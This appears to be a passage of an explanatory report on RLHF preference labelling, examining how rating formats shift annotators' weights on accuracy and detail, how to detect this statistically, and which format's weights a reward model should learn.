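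### Noise and weights in the same coefficient

When the attributes are known, fitting this model is a logistic regression on the differences between responses, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. The regression estimates a coefficient $\beta_{fk} = s_f w_{fk}$ for each attribute. It can't separate the sensitivity $s_f$ from the weights $w_{fk}$, because doubling the sensitivity and halving every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) shows more generally that choices with twice the usual amount of random error look exactly like choices with the usual amount and coefficients half the size. But the ratio of two coefficients from the same format equals the ratio of their weights, because the sensitivity cancels.

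For example, suppose format 1 has coefficients of 1.2 for accuracy and 0.6 for detail, while format 2 has 0.6 for both. Suppose also that tired annotators are half as sensitive to both qualities in format 1, which lowers its coefficients to 0.6 and 0.3. The table shows how often annotators choose A in three pairs when A appears equally often on the left and right.

| How A differs from B | Format 1 (1.2, 0.6) | Format 2 (0.6, 0.6) | Format 1, noisier (0.6, 0.3) |
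|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy +1, same detail | 77% | 65% | 65% |
| Same accuracy, detail +1 | 65% | 65% | 57% |
| Accuracy +1, detail −1.5 | 57% | 43% | 54% |

In the last pair, the log-odds are 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 in format 1, 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 in format 2 and 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15 in the noisier version of format 1. Noise can only move the share towards 50%, but a change in weights can move it past 50%, and here it makes B the majority choice. If each format supplies half the labels, the pooled share is 50%, and a reward model trained on them would score the two responses equally, even though each format favours one of them.

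One pair is not always enough to tell noise from a change in weights. The first pair gives 65% both in format 2 and in the noisier format 1. In the third pair, the noisier format's 54% could also come from coefficients of 1.05 and 0.6, which would mean that the only change was a slightly lower weight on accuracy. A developer needs pairs that differ in several ways to find out which coefficients have changed.

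A change in the ratio still doesn't show that annotators care less about accuracy. If they make random mistakes about which response is more accurate, the mistakes add to the overall noise and shrink both coefficients together. But if they can't tell a slightly inaccurate response from a very inaccurate one, which is the evaluability problem again, only the accuracy coefficient shrinks.

The same comparison works for scores of single responses. The researcher regresses the scores on the attributes within each prompt, as Chen and colleagues did for PRISM. The coefficients are in rating points, so they can't be compared directly with coefficients from choices, but the ratio of the accuracy coefficient to the detail coefficient has no units and can be compared with the same ratio from choices. Random error in the scores makes the estimates less precise but doesn't shrink them on average. If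 an annotator uses only the middle of the scale, all the estimates shrink.

### How many labels it takes

If a developer collects labels only for the third pair, the number needed in each format to detect the difference between shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. With shares of 57.4% and 42.6%, the developer would need roughly 175 labels per format. To distinguish format 1 from its noisier version, whose share is 53.7%, the developer would need about 2,800 labels for each.

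A significant difference between the shares could still come from noise. To rule that out, the developer can show that the share is above 50% in format 1 and below 50% in format 2, which takes about 350 labels per format for an 80% chance of success in each. Pairs that differ on only one attribute, like the first two in the table, require many more labels. Even if the developer splits the labels evenly between those two pairs, it takes about 1,300 per format to show that the ratio of the coefficients has changed. The experiment should therefore include many pairs in which the more accurate response is the less detailed one.

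These numbers apply only if the labels are independent, so 175 labels for one pair must come from 175 people. In practice, each annotator labels many pairs, and her labels are correlated because they reflect her tastes. If each person gives 20 labels and the correlation between labels from the same person is 0.05, the required number of labels roughly doubles. Having every annotator use both formats removes much of this increase, because each person's labels in one format can be compared with her labels in the other.

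### Running the experiment

Every pair should appear in both formats, with annotators randomly assigned to a format for each pair, so that differences between the pairs can't explain differences in labels between the formats. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a similar design for a different purpose. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes without help, and the researchers compared these labels with those people gave when AI suggestions appeared as text, as text with a note that an AI had made them, or as highlighted buttons.

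The developer should also have people other than the annotators measure the attributes before collecting the labels. Fact-checkers could count the errors in each response, and others could count the relevant points it covers. If the same annotators rate accuracy and choose a winner, they may give the response they prefer a higher accuracy rating, which would make accuracy look more influential than it was.

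Each label needs a record of the format that produced it, including the wording of the question, the attributes shown, the response scale and which response was on the left. A version name such as "interface version 4" is enough only if someone keeps a copy of that version. Some items should also appear twice in the same format to measure noise. The most useful repeats are pairs with a clear winner. An annotator who chooses A 57% of the time on a close pair will contradict herself on almost half of repeats even when she is paying full attention, so those repeats reveal little about how careful she is.

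With these data, the developer can fit an interaction model, in which the coefficient for attribute $k$ is $\beta_k$ in format 1 and $\beta_k + \delta_k$ in format 2. In the example, $\delta$ is −0.6 for accuracy and zero for detail. If format 2 is instead a noisier version of format 1, $\delta$ is −0.6 for accuracy and −0.3 for detail. Because $\delta$ for accuracy is the same in both cases, a significant value is not by itself evidence that the weights changed. To tell the two cases apart, the developer should compare three models.

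| Model for the second format | Extra coefficients for $K$ attributes | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Same $\beta_k$ as the first | 0 | No effect on sensitivity or weights |
| $c\,\beta_k$, with one $c$ for all attributes | 1 | More or less noise |
| $\beta_k + \delta_k$, each free | $K$ | Changes in the weights as well |

All three models should include a position term for each format. If the third fits significantly better than the second, the weights have changed relative to one another. The developer should choose the attributes in advance, because testing 20 of them at the 5% level will produce about one false positive even if the format has no effect.

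The developer should then check the result on labels not used for fitting, preferably from new prompts and new annotators. The improvement may look small even though the predicted winner changes with the format, because individual choices on a close pair are hard to predict. On the pair where the majority choice switches, a pooled model that predicts 50% has an average loss of 0.693, and a model with the right coefficients for each format has a loss of 0.682.

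### Confounding and correlated attributes

Without random assignment, a difference between annotators can look like a difference between formats. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, illustrate this with an example about pets. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose one 75% of the time. Adding a fish to the options changes nobody's preference. But suppose three quarters of cat people see only a cat and a dog, while three quarters of dog people also see a fish. People then choose the dog 50% of the time without a fish and 70% of the time with one. The fish seems to make dogs more appealing, but if both groups were equally likely to see it, people would choose the dog 62.5% of the time with or without the fish.

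In labelling, this would happen if subject experts compared long responses side by side while crowdworkers used a thumbs-up button in an app. If the experts give accuracy more weight than the crowdworkers do, the side-by-side format will seem to have caused the difference. Differences in prompts can cause the same problem, since the weight on length in PRISM varied with the subject of the conversation.

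Developers who can't randomise the formats can sometimes correct for how they assigned them. Tomlinson and colleagues weight each choice by the inverse of the probability that this kind of person would see those options. In the pet example, a cat person who sees the fish counts three times as much as one who doesn't, and the dog's share returns to 62.5% in both cases. This works only if the developer knows what separates the groups and each group sometimes uses both formats. For example, weighting can't show how experts would use the thumbs-up button if they never use it.

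Random assignment can also fail after the experiment starts. If a long form makes careless annotators quit, the people who finish it will be more careful than those who finish the short one. The developer should report how many people dropped out of each format and, where possible, compare everyone assigned to each format, including those who dropped out.

Correlated attributes cause a separate problem that random assignment doesn't solve. Suppose that whenever one response in a pair is 1 point more accurate than the other, it is also 1.5 points less detailed. The developer can then estimate only the combination $\beta_{\text{accuracy}} - 1.5\,\beta_{\text{detail}}$, which is 0.3 in format 1. Coefficients of 1.2 for accuracy and 0.6 for detail fit these labels as well as 0.3 and 0, so the developer can't tell whether detail matters.

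When the correlation is less extreme, developers can estimate the coefficients but need more labels. In an ordinary regression with two attributes whose correlation is $\rho$, the number of labels needed for a given precision rises by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, and logistic regression behaves similarly. A correlation of 0.5 increases the number by a third, and a correlation of 0.9 multiplies it by about five. Developers can reduce the correlation by editing responses, for example by inserting a false date without changing the length, or by cutting correct details.

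### A reward model with a format switch

A neural reward model has no list of coefficients to inspect, but a developer can give it the rating format as an input. The simplest way is to add a line to the prompt describing the form the annotator used. After training the model on labels from both formats, the developer scores the same two responses, A and B, once with each description. If A scores 0.3 above B with the first description and 0.3 below it with the second, the model has learned that the format affects which response annotators favor.

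The format can change a comparison only if its effect on the reward depends on the response, since a constant added to every reward in one format cancels out.

To find out which attributes are responsible, the developer can edit a response and measure how much the reward changes. For example, a false date might lower the reward by 1.2 with the description of format 1 and by 0.6 with that of format 2, while an extra relevant detail raises it by 0.6 with both. The ratio of the date's effect to the detail's effect then falls from 2 to 1. If both effects had halved, the simpler explanation would be that format 2 produces noisier labels. The developer can also train a control model with the format descriptions shuffled at random among the labels. Switching the description in that model should barely change the ratio, and any change that does appear indicates how large a change the method produces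 by chance.

The closest precedent is a reward model that takes a written context as an input. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned such a model and compared it with other models that judge responses. On datasets where the context behind each preference was known, supplying it generally helped models predict the preference. Such a context usually states what the user wants, such as a short answer, which a language model can already interpret. A description of a screen layout gives much less indication of which response people will choose, so the model would have to learn the connection from the labels.

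A limited search found no study that fitted format-specific weights to people's comparisons of AI responses, so this procedure is a proposal. Some recent datasets contain both kinds of label but weren't built for this test. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), people asked language models questions about a series of topics and, depending on the topic, either scored one response at a time or compared two side by side. Because people wrote their own questions, few responses would have labels in both formats.

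Annotators in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) always scored responses separately before comparing the same responses, so a difference between the two sets of labels could come from the order of the tasks. They also scored minimum requirements such as factual grounding and safety, but compared responses by overall preference. Having half the annotators compare first would separate the effect of order from the effect of format, and having them give an overall score would mean they judge the same thing in both tasks.

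### When nobody logged the format

Many existing datasets don't record which rating format an annotator used. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. They write the value of a response as $u(a, z)$, where $a$ is the response and $z$ is the hidden context, such as the annotator's income, the instructions she received or her mood. An unrecorded rating format fits this definition, although they don't study formats.

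They prove that a standard reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other responses in the data, over all the hidden contexts. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

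The Borda count can rank one response above another that the majority prefers. Suppose 60% of labels come from a format in which annotators look only at accuracy, and 40% from one in which they look only at detail.

| Response | Accuracy | Detail | Beats X | Beats Y | Beats Z | Average against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
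| Z | 1 | 2 | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most labels favour X over Y, but the reward model ranks Y first because Y always beats Z. If the developers had left out Z, the model would have ranked X first. When formats produce conflicting labels, the ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developers collected.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if hidden context only adds independent random error, with the same distribution for every response, the reward model will normally rank responses by their average value. A change in weights doesn't meet this condition, because it predictably raises the value of detailed responses and lowers that of accurate ones. More generally, they show that even unlimited comparisons aren't always enough to recover the ranking by average value, because a choice shows which response an annotator prefers in a given context but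 not how strongly.

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, has the reward model predict a range of values for each response. In one version, the model gives each response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Developers train it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, as they would a standard reward model. If the choices involving a response are close to even whatever its rival is, the model can explain this with a large $\sigma$. A second version divides the range of possible values into steps and predicts a probability for each.

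Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a dataset with $r^2$, the share of the total variation in value that comes from differences between the responses' means. The rest comes from the spread within each response. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one.

| Training labels | $r^2$, mean and standard deviation | $r^2$, steps |
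|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

With both versions, $r^2$ was lowest when the labels mixed the two criteria, even though the models had no information about which criterion an annotator had used. But the harmlessness labels alone gave an $r^2$ of 0.53 in the second version, the same as the mixed labels gave in the first. A developer therefore can't conclude from one value of $r^2$ that a dataset mixes criteria, and needs to compare datasets using the same kind of model.

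A low $r^2$ also doesn't show that the format is responsible. In the pooled example, the 50% share came from equal numbers of labels from formats 1 and 2. The same share, and the same shares on every other pair, would result if all annotators used one format but half the labels came from a group with the first set of weights and half from a group with the second. Any method that uses only the responses and the labels must therefore give the same answer in both cases. To measure the effect of the format, a developer can randomise and log it in a new round of labelling, then train the distributional model with and without the format as an input and compare the spread. Some spread will remain however much the developer records, because random error also counts as hidden context.

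Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that developers read the responses with the widest predicted ranges, or train language models to avoid them. They tested the second idea on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. When they ranked answers by the bottom of the predicted range, using the version with steps, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on the helpfulness labels fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This ranking is sensible when the disagreement is about harm, but if the disagreement comes from two forms that give different weights to detail, it would penalise detailed answers simply because the developers had used both forms.

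### Tests for context effects

Researchers who study consumer choices have developed other tests for preferences that change with the situation. Most start from the standard model's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding a third option doesn't change the odds of choosing the first over the second. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) lets each option raise or lower the appeal of every other option that appears with it, then tests whether this model fits significantly better than the standard one. In simulations where the standard model was true, the test wrongly rejected it slightly less than 5% of the time, as intended.

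Seshadri and colleagues also prove that their model's parameters can't be determined if every choice involves the same number of options. Most RLHF data consists of pairs, so it can't determine them. Four responses, for example, form only six pairs, which give six probabilities to observe, but the model has 11 free parameters. To determine the parameters, a developer would need annotators to choose among three or more responses some of the time.

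Tomlinson and Benson avoid this limit by working with attributes. In *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020), they let the weight on each attribute depend on the average attributes of the options on offer:

$$w(C) = \theta + A\,\bar{x}_C.$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of basic weights, $\bar{x}_C$ is the list of average attributes in the set of options $C$, and the matrix $A$ determines how each average changes each weight. In hotel bookings, for example, people who saw more hotels on sale were more willing to pay a high price. Researchers could use the same equation with labels for language models to test whether accuracy has less weight when both responses are long. Replacing $\bar{x}_C$ with the format gives the interaction model for formats.

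This model can work with pairs, but Tomlinson and Benson found effects in only some of the paired data they examined. People asked to choose the more compact of two US congressional districts showed a clear effect when the analysis used six measures of shape. With 27 measures, the model had 729 extra parameters and did not fit significantly better. Neither of two surveys in which people chose between hypothetical cars showed a significant effect. Testing for a format effect is less demanding because a second format adds only one interaction term per attribute.

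An apparent context effect can come from differences between people. Seshadri and colleagues rejected the standard model using surveys of how people in the San Francisco area travelled to work and to the shops (p = 10⁻⁷). Tomlinson and colleagues later reanalysed the same data, using information about the travellers to allow different kinds of people to have different preferences. Adding context effects then no longer improved the fit significantly. The travellers' options depended on who they were, as in the pet example. In hotel booking data, however, the context effects remained significant after similar controls.

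These tests measure the influence of the other options, not of how the task is presented. If developers changed the wording of a question halfway through a project but kept sampling responses the same way, the tests would probably not detect the change. They could detect a format that always came with different options, such as a form for ranking four responses used alongside a form for comparing two, but they couldn't separate the effect of the form from the effect of the extra responses.

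Shares can also change without the predicted change in weights. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), researchers varied cues in the description of a choice and tested 12 language models as decision-makers. The cues substantially affected every model's choices, but only a quarter of the combinations of model and cue produced the predicted shift in how much the attributes mattered. The AI models were choosing for themselves, so we can't infer from this how often the same happens with people. But the result is a reason for developers to estimate the coefficients as well as compare the shares.

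### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that asking annotators for their reasons can be an unreliable way to find out what they weighed. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After four of the choices, the next page showed the response they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", with a request to justify the choice. In 91% of the 200 swaps, participants did not say that anything was wrong. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had earlier found it in choices between photographs of faces.

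| What the written justification contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| A statement that this was not their choice | 9.0% |
| Reasons that matched the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that matched the swapped response | 21.0% |
| General praise that could apply to either | 35.5% |

In about a fifth of cases, people defended the response they had rejected. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer was a planet. But more than a third of the justifications matched the original choice, so many participants may have remembered what they chose without noticing or mentioning the swap. Participants also saw only one response on the second page, without the letter A or B, which made the swap hard to notice.

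The experiment gives no direct evidence about weights. Wu made the swap after people had chosen, so it couldn't have affected what they weighed when choosing, and ordinary labelling projects don't replace people's answers. The result matters mainly for studies that use written reasons to explain a difference between formats, as Bansal and colleagues did. If participants can give plausible reasons for choices they didn't make, the reasons they give for their actual choices may also be plausible but wrong.

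Wu also trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing some of the labels. Both models are small by current standards. Their accuracy on unaltered test labels fell as follows.

| Labels reversed at random | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

A developer who watched only accuracy would probably not notice that 10% of labels had been reversed. The difference in reward between chosen and rejected responses shrank faster than accuracy fell. It had halved by the time 16% of labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. With 10% reversed, DeBERTa models also ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from models trained on the original labels, though retraining alone might change some rankings.

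Random reversals are expected to do limited damage. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed, a share $p$ becomes

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

As long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed at random, $p'$ stays on the same side of 50%, so we can still identify the right winner with enough labels. In the earlier example, moving from format 1 to format 2 lowers A's share from 57% to 43%, which means a net 15% of the labels for that pair switch from A to B. If the same 15% had been reversed at random, A would still have won 55% of the time. For the same number of changed labels, a change in weights does more harm because it moves them all towards the more detailed response.

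In Wu's targeted tests, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs whose responses were closest in reward nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Format effects should also be concentrated in close pairs, so random reversals probably understate them. But the targeted reversals are too severe to stand in for a format effect. They changed every label in the close pairs, whether the more accurate or the more detailed response had won, whereas a format that favours detail would leave the label unchanged wherever the more detailed response had already won.

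Accuracy is even worse at revealing format effects than random errors. Wu measured accuracy against unaltered labels, so errors in the training labels could lower it. When training and test labels come from the same form, as in Bansal and colleagues' same-format evaluations, both reflect the form's effects, so accuracy can stay just as high.

Extra noise doesn't always shrink every coefficient together, because it can also change which features a neural reward model relies on. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% reversed and 0.29 with 30% reversed. The reversals were unrelated to length, so the models seem to have relied more on an easy feature when the labels became less informative. If a reward model trained on format 2 gives more weight to length than one trained on format 1, the developer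 therefore needs to rule out noise as the cause. To do this, the developer can reverse format 1 labels at random until the labels on repeated items are as inconsistent as in format 2, then train another model on them. Noise is a sufficient explanation if that model gives length as much weight as the format 2 model does. Otherwise, the format 2 labels probably contain a real preference for longer responses.

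## Which format's weights should a reward model learn?

Suppose an experiment has confirmed the pattern in the two-answer example. In format 1, which collects separate scores, annotators give accuracy three times as much weight as detail (0.6 and 0.2). In format 2, which shows two responses side by side, they give accuracy only a third more weight than detail (0.4 and 0.3). The developer still has to decide which ratio the reward model should learn, and can't do that by collecting more labels.

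*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general result that explains why. It models a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with her behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the pair compatible, such as one that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward. Observing her behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function, even if we could predict what she would do in every situation.

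Perhaps annotators value accuracy and detail in the ratio found in format 1, where they score responses separately, and the side-by-side display in format 2 distracts them from accuracy. Or they may value them in the ratio found in format 2, and separate scoring makes them overlook missing detail. They may also value them in a third ratio that both formats distort. All three explanations predict the same labels.

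Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that this doesn't break the tie. One of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Any sensible explanation also has an about equally simple counterpart that reverses both the planner and the reward. For example, annotators might prefer inaccurate answers but always choose the answer they like less. These results assume a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible explanation has to specify many details, such as why an irrelevant number affects the price people offer for chocolate more than for wine.

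To choose between explanations, a developer must make assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they can't come from observation alone. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, assumes that people usually choose the response they value more and otherwise err at random. Some normative assumptions are uncontroversial, such as treating a label as a mistake if the annotator misread a date, which nearly everyone would do.

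Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want the money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and infer from his confidence that he will win. She would make the same call in either case, but through different reasoning. Similarly, a recording that shows an annotator never opened the cited source suggests that she overlooked an error, though treating her label as a mistake still assumes that she would have cared. Asking her what she values could also influence her answer, because the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

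### Preferences that practice uncovers

The economist Charles Plott, whose experiments with Grether had failed to remove preference reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have consistent preferences but learn to act on them only through practice, with incentives and feedback. The best evidence for it comes from the market experiments in which reversals disappeared. If annotators' weights in the two formats moved towards a single ratio with experience, that ratio would be a natural one for the reward model to learn.

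But people can become consistent without discovering anything. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein, in *Making Better Decisions*, cite an experiment in which arbitrary numbers based on people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for wine, even though the participants were MBA students and an auction set the prices. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that the dollar amounts people give in surveys on public issues express attitudes, not economic preferences. If an annotator's score of 80 only expresses how much she likes an answer, it may not reflect any trade-off between accuracy and detail that practice could uncover.

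Annotators also rarely get feedback that could help them act on what they already care about, such as learning that a program crashed or a date was wrong. If an annotator is told instead that a researcher preferred the other response, she learns the researcher's preferences, and that alone could make her weights converge across formats.

### Standards for building a preference

People who construct their preferences as they answer can do so well or badly. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, therefore call for a "building code" for preference measurement, a set of guidelines to guard against faults in the process. They say the code should depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. A company that wants to predict which answer users will click may want annotators to judge as hastily as users do. A company designing a medical assistant should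 want them to consider things a hurried user would miss.

A developer can use such a code to criticise a format without knowing anyone's true weights. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) objected that conventional willingness-to-pay surveys place unrealistic mental demands on respondents. A rating form has a similar fault if raters must give a long technical answer one overall score and have no way to check its claims.

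There is a little evidence that better procedures can remove a known bias. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a test in which two managers of oyster habitats used a more deliberative style of thinking to weigh their objectives, and their weights appeared free of the prominence effect. This is encouraging, but the test included only two people, and weights free of one bias may have others.

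Standards may also allow more than one answer. One careful rubric might start with the evidence for each claim and another with what the user needs to know, and the first could lead annotators to give accuracy more weight. If both rubrics are clear and manageable, the standards provide no reason to reject either.

### The format closest to use

Most users read one answer at a time, which is a reason to collect separate scores. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often compare options when they choose but experience only one of them afterwards, so a difference can seem more important during the comparison than it will feel later. An annotator who sees two answers side by side may notice that A lacks a paragraph that B contains, but a user who sees only A may never miss it. By this argument, the lower weight on detail in format 1 is closer to the user's experience.

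In 2021, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the original experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. In one, people imagined selling 80, 160 or 240 books. Those who compared the figures overestimated how much happier larger sales would make them, relative to people who considered only one figure, but they did not overestimate the effect of differences in kind. FORRT's public database of replications lists the overall outcome as mixed, under *Distinction Bias*. If the result carries over to text, comparing responses should exaggerate the importance of an extra hundred words more than that of a missing safety warning.

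Separate scores often reflect what is easy to judge instead of what is important, as Hsee argued in 1998. A user who reads only one answer may be satisfied with a wrong medication dose and then take it. Her satisfaction while reading is a reasonable guide to tone and readability but a poor guide to accuracy. Seeing a second answer with a different dose would prompt an annotator to check, and errors that users would miss are worth catching during training.

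### Labels that suit the algorithm

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed their driving-game interfaces to make people's choices fit the formula that the learning algorithm assumes, without changing what people want. They argue that any formula will leave out some influences on people's choices, so developers can reduce the mismatch by changing the choices as well as the formula. They see some value in this even if developers had a perfect description of how people choose, because labels that follow a simpler rule may allow easier algorithms or require less data.

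However, a good fit doesn't show that the labels reflect what people want. Suppose a form displays each response's word count in large type, and every annotator picks the longer response. A Bradley-Terry model could predict almost every label, and the resulting reward model would score responses only by length. Unlike the researchers in the driving game, a developer who has to learn the rewards from labels can't check for this problem. Fit is more useful for choosing between formats that are acceptable on other grounds.

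### Rankings that hold in every admissible format

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid having to decide which choices reveal a person's true preferences. They describe a choice situation as a set of options $X$ and an "ancillary condition" $d$, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect how anyone evaluates the options. The way a form presents the options is an example. If $c(X,d)$ is what a person would choose, then $x$ is unambiguously chosen over $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, when

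$$y \notin c(X,d) \quad \text{for every admissible } (X,d) \text{ that contains both } x \text{ and } y.$$

In words, she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. So any action she would choose in an admissible situation counts as at least defensible. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs of options.

For example, we can add a third answer, C, to answers A and B. We keep the scores for accuracy and detail fixed and compute the rewards with each format's weights.

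| Response | Accuracy | Detail | Reward in format 1 | Reward in format 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

If annotators always choose the response with the highest reward, A and B both rank above C, but they remain unranked against each other because their order depends on the format. B beats C on both attributes, so any positive weights would give that result. A is less detailed than C, but it wins whenever accuracy has more than a third of detail's weight. A beats B only when accuracy has more than 2.5 times detail's weight, which is true in format 1 and false in format 2.

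Real annotators make errors, so the definition needs some adjustment. In the Bradley-Terry model, C would still win between 17% and 29% of its comparisons with A or B, and a single such label would prevent a ranking if "never" is read strictly. A developer could instead rank options by majority choice or estimated reward. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking contains no cycles, but they assume that every finite set of options appears in some admissible situation. If annotators only see pairs, they could choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and the definition would accept all three rankings.

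A reward model can't easily leave A and B unranked, because it gives each response a number. If the developer removes the conflicting labels, the model will still rank A and B using what it learned from other pairs. Training it to give them equal rewards doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose correcting a small error in A raises its accuracy to 8.5. The new version scores higher than A in both formats, so if A and B were equally good, it should also score higher than B. But its rewards are 5.9 in format 1 and 4.6 in format 2, and the second is still lower than B's. To preserve the uncertainty, the developer could train a separate reward model for each format and treat a response as better only when both models give it the higher reward.

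The result also depends on which formats are admissible. Adding a format can remove rankings but not create them. For example, a third format in which detail counts four times as much as accuracy would leave A and C unranked too. Excluding format 2 would rank A above B. Bernheim and Rangel suggest excluding situations in which people misunderstand their options or fail to process the available information. In their example, someone chooses one option after hearing both described, but chooses the other after receiving part of the description in writing. If the room was too dark to read, the first choice is the better guide. The same reasoning would exclude a labelling form that cuts off the end of long responses. In less obvious cases, they propose provisionally excluding the situation and checking whether restoring it changes the conclusions.

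They reject asking people which of their conflicting choices they prefer, because the answer may also depend on how the question is presented, and the same problem can arise with every further question. Their approach is most useful when conflicts are rare, in which case it gives almost the same answer as ordinary preference theory. It helps little when a developer mainly needs to rank close pairs like A and B.

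### One conflict, five decisions

Faced with the conflicting labels for A and B, a team would do different things under each of the five approaches.

| Basis for the decision | What the team does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered preferences | Give annotators practice and factual feedback in both formats, then use the ratio they settle on | Each format settles on its own ratio |
| A building code | Look for faults in both forms, fix them and collect new labels | Both forms meet the standard and still disagree |
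| Match to use | Use format 1 if people will read one answer, and check the facts separately | Many users compare answers before relying on one |
| Fit to the algorithm | Use the format whose labels the reward model predicts better | The better fit comes from something trivial, such as length |
| Agreement across formats | Keep the rankings above C and leave A and B undecided | Too few useful rankings remain |

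None of these approaches supports pooling the labels in whatever proportions the team happened to collect them. Some work well together. For example, the team could use a building code to decide which formats are admissible, then keep the rankings on which those formats agree. But matching the format to its use can conflict with a building code, because users may read in the hurried way that the code is meant to prevent.

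### Whose judgment a label represents

The choice also depends on why annotators' judgments should count. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about some matter, or have authority to decide as representatives of a population. Coyne doesn't compare rating formats, but each role suggests a different way to resolve conflicts between formats.

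If annotators stand in for the designers, the better format is the one whose labels match what the designers would have said. For example, OpenAI's researchers wrote in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used agreement with their own labels to help select annotators. Designers who take this approach can overrule the annotators on A and B. But their own verdicts may also depend on the format in which they see the responses, so they would do better to decide how much detail a point of accuracy is worth before looking at the labels.

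If annotators provide evidence about facts, the team can test the formats against verified answers. For a question about a medication dose, the better format is the one in which annotators more often identify the correct dose, and extra detail shouldn't affect that judgment. There are no verified answers when annotators provide evidence about a community's standards, such as what people find offensive. Coyne recommends using a representative sample and keeping the share of people who hold each view, not just the majority view. High agreement among annotators doesn't indicate quality here, because the community itself may be divided.

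If annotators have authority to decide, designers can't collect labels in both formats and then pick the result they like, because the designers would be making the decision while presenting it as the public's. Coyne warns that companies may appear to pass responsibility to annotators while keeping control of the process. To avoid this, a team could commit to a format before collecting labels, or let a representative panel choose one after seeing how the formats differ.

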